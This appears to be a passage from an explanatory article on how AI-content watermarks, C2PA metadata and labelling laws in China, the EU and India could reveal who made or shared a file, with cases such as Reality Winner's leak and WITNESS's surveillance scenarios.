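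OpenAI apparently identified an account by its prompts in the Maine case, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they can search every account for a phrase. Limits on data retention help protect users from being traced, since a provider that has erased both the chat and any fingerprint of it has nothing to match the output against.

### Printer dots and Reality Winner

Many colour laser printers add a grid of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, to every page. Manufacturers introduced such codes to help governments catch counterfeiters. In 2005 the EFF decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

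According to its affidavit, the FBI used print and email records to trace a leak to Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, though people often cite the dots as the reason she was caught. In May 2017 Winner printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news site. Reporters there showed a copy to the government to verify it. The pages looked creased, which suggested someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with *The Intercept*.

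Agents arrested her on 3 June, two days before *The Intercept* published its scans. Robert Graham, a security researcher, then decoded the dots in the scans and found a printing date of 9 May. The FBI could have read the same dots on its own copy, but the affidavit doesn't mention them. Nobody has shown that the dots played any part in the arrest.

The case is still a useful precedent, but because of the agency's print log rather than the yellow dots that are usually cited. The dots identify a printer, much as Claude's watermark identifies a model. The agency could name a person because its log recorded who had printed what.

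### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Besides a label that people can see or hear, providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the content's attributes, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The *Measures* also encourage providers to add a digital watermark.

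Social media platforms have to check uploads for these labels. When a platform identifies AI content, it adds its own name or code and another content number, according to HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*. A single video may carry one number from the company that generated it and another from the site that spread it. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting or altering the labels, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

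These fields don't include the user's name, but a company that numbers each file can presumably look up who received it, and China's real-name rules tie the account to a person. A user such as a satirist may ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who asked.

### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

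The law requires only a mark that shows AI was involved. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance signed by about 190 organisations, goes a little further. Signatories generally add signed metadata and an invisible watermark, although the watermark is enough for ordinary text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The code encourages them to name the company and the AI system and record the time, but they should keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata.

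For log matching, the first draft of the code required providers to log or fingerprint their output "where necessary", according to Freshfields, a law firm. The final version makes this optional. A signatory that chooses to do this may log only the model's output, must respect the protection of journalists' sources, and must delete the log once it has served its purpose. The code creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

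Signatories also have to provide a detector. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead, but those experts include the police. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists law enforcement among the groups that can already apply for access. Police who get access can learn without a warrant that Claude probably helped write a leaflet, but not which user it helped.

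This European law also affects people outside Europe, because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit the watermarks to one region and so marks Claude's text worldwide. Claude isn't available in China, so a watermark in a Chengdu student's essay would suggest that he had used an intermediary to reach a foreign chatbot.

### What India requires

India's rules on synthetic content came into force on 20 February 2026. They require a label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier, which nobody may remove. The rules cover realistic audio and video but not text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes, so they don't apply to a written leaflet.

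WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) points out that the identifier shows which platform's computers handled the content but not how someone made it. If a human rights group uses AI to subtitle footage of a beating, the file may permanently carry the platform's identifier but no record that the AI only added subtitles. WITNESS, which helps people use video to expose abuses, also found nothing in the rules to stop the government from making a platform match identifiers to accounts.

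Under a separate provision, if a user breaks the rules on synthetic content, a platform may disclose her identity to someone who claims to be the victim, in accordance with applicable law. The rules don't require the platform to warn her first or get a court's approval. The provision wasn't in the government's consultation draft.

| Rules | What the mark must reveal | What else could lead to the user |
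|---|---|---|
| China | That AI was involved, and which provider | Content numbers, real-name accounts, and logs of people who ask for unlabelled files |
| European Union | That AI was involved | The provider's ordinary logs; extra logging is optional |
| India | That AI was involved, and which platform | The unique identifier, and disclosure to people who say they are victims |

### How reliable the marks are

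Providers have published little about how often their marks survive or give false results. Anthropic expects a text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and gives no error rate. The European code calls on signatories to demonstrate low error rates but sets no numerical limit.

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a related kind of watermark on passages that people had thoroughly reworded. They needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, to detect it with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A reworded essay might therefore be long enough to identify its author, but a reworded leaflet probably wouldn't be. Even at that rate, a police force that tested ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

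Metadata is less reliable online. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real.

Software that guesses from style whether AI wrote a text, without a provider's key, can be much less fair. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven such detectors wrongly classed an average of 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors may be much better, but many exiles are among those at risk of this mistake.

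A correctly detected watermark can also be misleading. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that human writing might test positive after Claude had only proofread or translated it. The risk is small for proofreading, since Claude changes few words, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. If a Uyghur woman wrote an account of a detention camp and had Claude translate it into English, a government spokesman could claim that a machine had produced her testimony. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations from marking, but Claude marks them anyway.

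### Who gains and who is exposed

Suppose somebody makes a fake nude image of a teacher and sends it to her pupils' parents. A mark showing that AI was involved helps her prove the image is fake. If the mark names the AI company, she knows where to complain, and the company can look for the account that made the image and give the police a name if they bring the right legal papers. To guard against fraud, a bank that receives a recording of a customer approving a transfer could likewise check it for OpenAI's audio watermark before paying.

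An offender who runs an open model at home may leave no mark or log, so tracing will mostly identify people who use a mainstream service and don't think about being traced.

The teacher gets most of the benefit from the mark that shows AI was involved and a log that only the provider can search. Putting an account number in the file would add little for police who can get a warrant in time. Its main advantage is that it could still work after the provider had deleted the conversation, and its main drawback is that everyone who received the file would have the number.

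Even a mark without an account number can expose someone. A satirist might use an AI service to make a video of her president dancing in a bathtub full of money. The EU code lets satire carry a less intrusive visible label, but the hidden mark stays. If the metadata includes the time the video was made, as the code encourages, police in a harsher country could ask phone companies which customers had connected to that service at that minute. In India, the president could say he was the victim and ask the platform for her name. Her anonymity would then depend on whether the platform judged that she had broken the rules.

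If someone films soldiers shooting at a crowd and uses an AI tool to blur the protesters' faces, the tool may mark the video as AI-manipulated, and the army can then call it a fake. The human rights group WITNESS already sees officials dismiss real footage this way. The European code encourages providers to record the type of edit, which would let the person who filmed the video show that the tool changed only the faces. The code also requires detectors to work on files with blurred faces, so that a journalist can check a video without uploading the faces in it.

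### WITNESS and the reply that identity is optional

WITNESS contributed to the European code and considers C2PA the best open provenance standard available, but it has worried for years about what governments might do with the standard. WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA* describes a hypothetical law that uses C2PA to make journalists identify themselves, and a hypothetical activist who accidentally includes her location in a file. Ordinary metadata had already exposed someone's location in 2012, when a magazine published a photograph of the software entrepreneur John McAfee. Its hidden coordinates revealed that he was in Guatemala while police in Belize wanted to question him.

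In July 2026 WITNESS launched a longer report on the surveillance risk, which sets out seven scenarios. According to *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), the harm could come from governments that misuse the rules, from control over the system's architecture, or from badly made tools. WITNESS's associate director, Mahsa Alimardani, summarized the group's position: "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure."

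Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She entered her name when she installed the software, which by default adds her account details to every file. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, the file includes her name.

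In another scenario, footage can be traced without a name. A human rights organisation removes its staff's identities from war footage but leaves in the editing tool's signature. It has openly published other videos made with the same tool. Few people in the region use that tool, so the army can match the signatures and work out who was filming.

Checking a file can also leave a record. Some verification software contacts an outside server, which may log the viewer's IP address, the time and the item she checked. A government with access to those logs could learn who had checked a leaked video.

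C2PA replies that its standard makes identity optional, which is a fair description. A tool can sign a file without naming the person who used it, names go in through a separate extension, and users can redact sensitive details. The maker of the filmmaker's software could therefore protect her without any change to the standard, by leaving her name out unless she asked to include it.

But her distributors had already required her to use the software if she wanted to do business with them, and a government could require people to attach their names to what they publish. WITNESS notes that such a law would require no change to the standard. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews available technical ways to connect government identity systems to the standard. WITNESS therefore wants legal limits as well as better settings, including a ban on personal information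 by default and a requirement that platforms get a court's approval before revealing who a user is.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents abuses and wants to prove that she works for an agency such as Reuters without giving her name. The agency would rather be unable to tell which of its photographers signed the picture, so that no government could force it to identify her. Cryptography like that used in anonymous credentials could let her prove only that she belongs to the agency. But if the agency has only two photographers in the city, its name on the picture may be enough to find her.
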